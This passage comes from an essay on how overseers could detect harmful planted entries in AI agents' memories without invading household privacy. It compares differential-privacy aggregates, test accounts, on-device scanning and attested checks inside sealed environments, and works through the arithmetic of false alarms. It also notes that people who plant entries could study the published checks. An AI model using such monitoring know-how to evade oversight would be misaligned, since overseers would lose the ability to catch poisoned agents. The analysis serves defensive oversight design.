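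Later systems offer firmer guarantees. *Urania*, published by Google researchers in 2025, uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the published result. Later that year, Google described a system that also runs the analysis inside trusted execution environments, so its staff see only the totals.

The stronger the privacy guarantee, the less such a system can reveal about a rare fault. If 100 agents in a million all picked up the same shortcut, they might form a group large enough to report. If each had a different harmful memory, each would be placed in a larger group about something like shopping or calendars, and the harmful memories wouldn't show up. Differential privacy necessarily hides a fault in a single agent, because a result that exposed it would depend on one person's data. Aggregate analysis is therefore nearly useless to Rob,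 though it suits a provider looking for a widespread problem.

### Agents that belong to nobody

Evaluators can also set up accounts for invented people, as Jarin and colleagues did for FORGETMENOT. The evaluators can then read and publish everything in the accounts, and they know what the right answers should be. This works well for questions about a product, such as whether it deletes data as claimed.

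Test accounts can easily miss rare faults. If one agent in 10,000 develops a harmful memory and test accounts behave like real ones, 1,000 test accounts would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one case. Evaluators would need about 30,000 accounts for a 95% chance. They can improve the odds by trying to provoke a fault, but only if they already suspect it.

### Scanning on the device

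An overseer could check real memories without collecting them by running the check on the user's device. The main precedent is Apple's 2021 plan to search photos on users' devices for known images of child sexual abuse before the photos reached iCloud. Apple's staff would have reviewed an account after about 30 matches. Cryptography Engineering, Matthew Green's blog, calls the plan a big mistake that would have made it possible for governments to enforce many kinds of scanning.

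In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (October 2021), 14 security experts, including several who had worked on *Keys under doormats*, made four main arguments against the technique in general. Scanning searches everyone's device without suspicion, even if the software reports only a few people. Users can't easily tell what the software is looking for, and a government could demand that political material be added to a list of abuse images. The software adds a weakness to every device that carries it. And it may not catch the people it is meant for, since they can study it on their own devices, while innocent people suffer from its errors.

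Levy and Robinson, the two British officials who had proposed the silent participant, disagreed in a 2022 paper on child safety. They found no reason why scanning on the device could not be safe in many situations. They thought the debate should be about particular designs and harms, because a scanner for known images is very different from one that tries to detect grooming in conversations. Child protection groups in different countries could vouch for a list of images, which would make it hard for one government to add others. Apple's plan included a similar safeguard, but the company abandoned the plan in December 2022.

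Levy and Robinson are right that the design matters, but a safeguard for a fixed list of images wouldn't help much with agent memory. Nobody has a list of every sentence that could lead an agent to skip a confirmation, so the check would have to judge meaning. That kind of scanning is the hardest to limit and the most likely to make mistakes.

Whether a scan is acceptable depends largely on who gets the result. Since 2021, Apple has offered a feature that detects nudity in children's messages on the device and warns the child without reporting to Apple. People also accept virus scanners, which search their files for their own benefit. A scanner that told only Ines and Rob about a planted instruction would be similar. If it reported to a regulator, the arguments in *Bugs in Our Pockets* would apply almost fully, because the household couldn't refuse the scan or limit what it looked for later.

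### Running the check inside the seal

An overseer could also put the check in the sealed environment where the agent already runs. Gloria Z proposes this for AI governance generally. Every request would have to pass through safety filters and logging inside the environment, so no person would need to monitor users' chats. An auditor would verify the set-up much as a user's phone does, by checking the attestation against published code.

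This would address the complaint that people can't tell what scanning software is looking for. If the overseer publishes the check and the attestation covers it, the overseer can't secretly replace a search for skipped confirmations with a search for political opinions. The environment can limit the output to a yes or no, or to a count over many agents. This approach would also work for agents whose memory the provider can't read.

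The number of questions should also be limited. Each yes-or-no answer reveals little, but 20 of them can distinguish between more than a million possibilities, so an overseer who could ask anything could learn almost as much as by reading the memory. The overseer should therefore have to publish each new question before asking it. The drawback is that people who plant harmful entries can study the published questions too.

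Gloria Z considers the hardware the biggest unsolved problem because outsiders can't easily audit the chips that everything else depends on. That may rule out the method for a treaty between hostile states. For a household agent, the check is more likely to fail by misjudging an entry, which sealing doesn't prevent.

### How many alarms would be real?

When harmful memories are rare, even a good check produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider has one million agents, of which 100 have a harmful memory. A check catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

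```
true alarms      0.95 × 100         =     95
false alarms     0.01 × 999,900     =  9,999
share harmful    95 ÷ (95 + 9,999)  =  0.94%
```

If people read every flagged memory, less than 1% of what they read would be harmful. They would read the private notes of 9,999 households for no benefit and still miss five harmful memories. Reading only the flagged memories is far better than reading all one million, but it is hard to call it targeted.

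An error rate of 1% is also optimistic compared with DriftGuard's results, and here it applies to whole agents rather than to single entries. If a check wrongly flagged 1% of entries and its errors were independent, it would flag about a third of harmless agents with 40 entries each.

Checking flagged memories a second time could help a great deal, and so could asking the user about them. In the table, the second check has the same error rates as the first. In the rows with a user, the software first shows the flagged entry to its user, who forwards 80% of the real problems and 5% of the false alarms, both of which are invented figures.

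| Procedure | Harmful memories that people read | Harmless memories that people read | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two checks with independent errors | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Two checks with similar errors | 90 | 2,000 | 4% |
| One check, then the user | 76 | 500 | 13% |
| Two independent checks, then the user | 72 | 5 | 94% |

The third row assumes that the second check repeats a fifth of the first one's false alarms. This is a risk if both checks are language models reading the same text, since both may flag an odd but harmless sentence. A different kind of check would probably repeat fewer false alarms. For example, it could rerun the agent inside the sealed environment without the flagged entry and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

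How much users can help depends on what the overseer asks them. If the overseer asks only for permission and 40% of users agree regardless of what the entry contains, people would read 38 harmful memories and about 4,000 harmless ones, all with the users' consent. The harmful share would be the same as if no one had been asked. It rises only if users look at the entry and judge it. Ines could dismiss many false alarms in seconds because she knows why the agent wrote the line. Walter would still have no say, so the overseer should get only the flagged entry, not the whole file.

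If the user is the problem, he can dismiss the alarm, so someone else, such as a judge or several key holders acting together, would have to let the overseer read the memory. One alarm would be a poor reason to do so, since fewer than one in 100 alarms is real. If a second, independent check agreed, the chance that the alarm was real would be nearly one in two.
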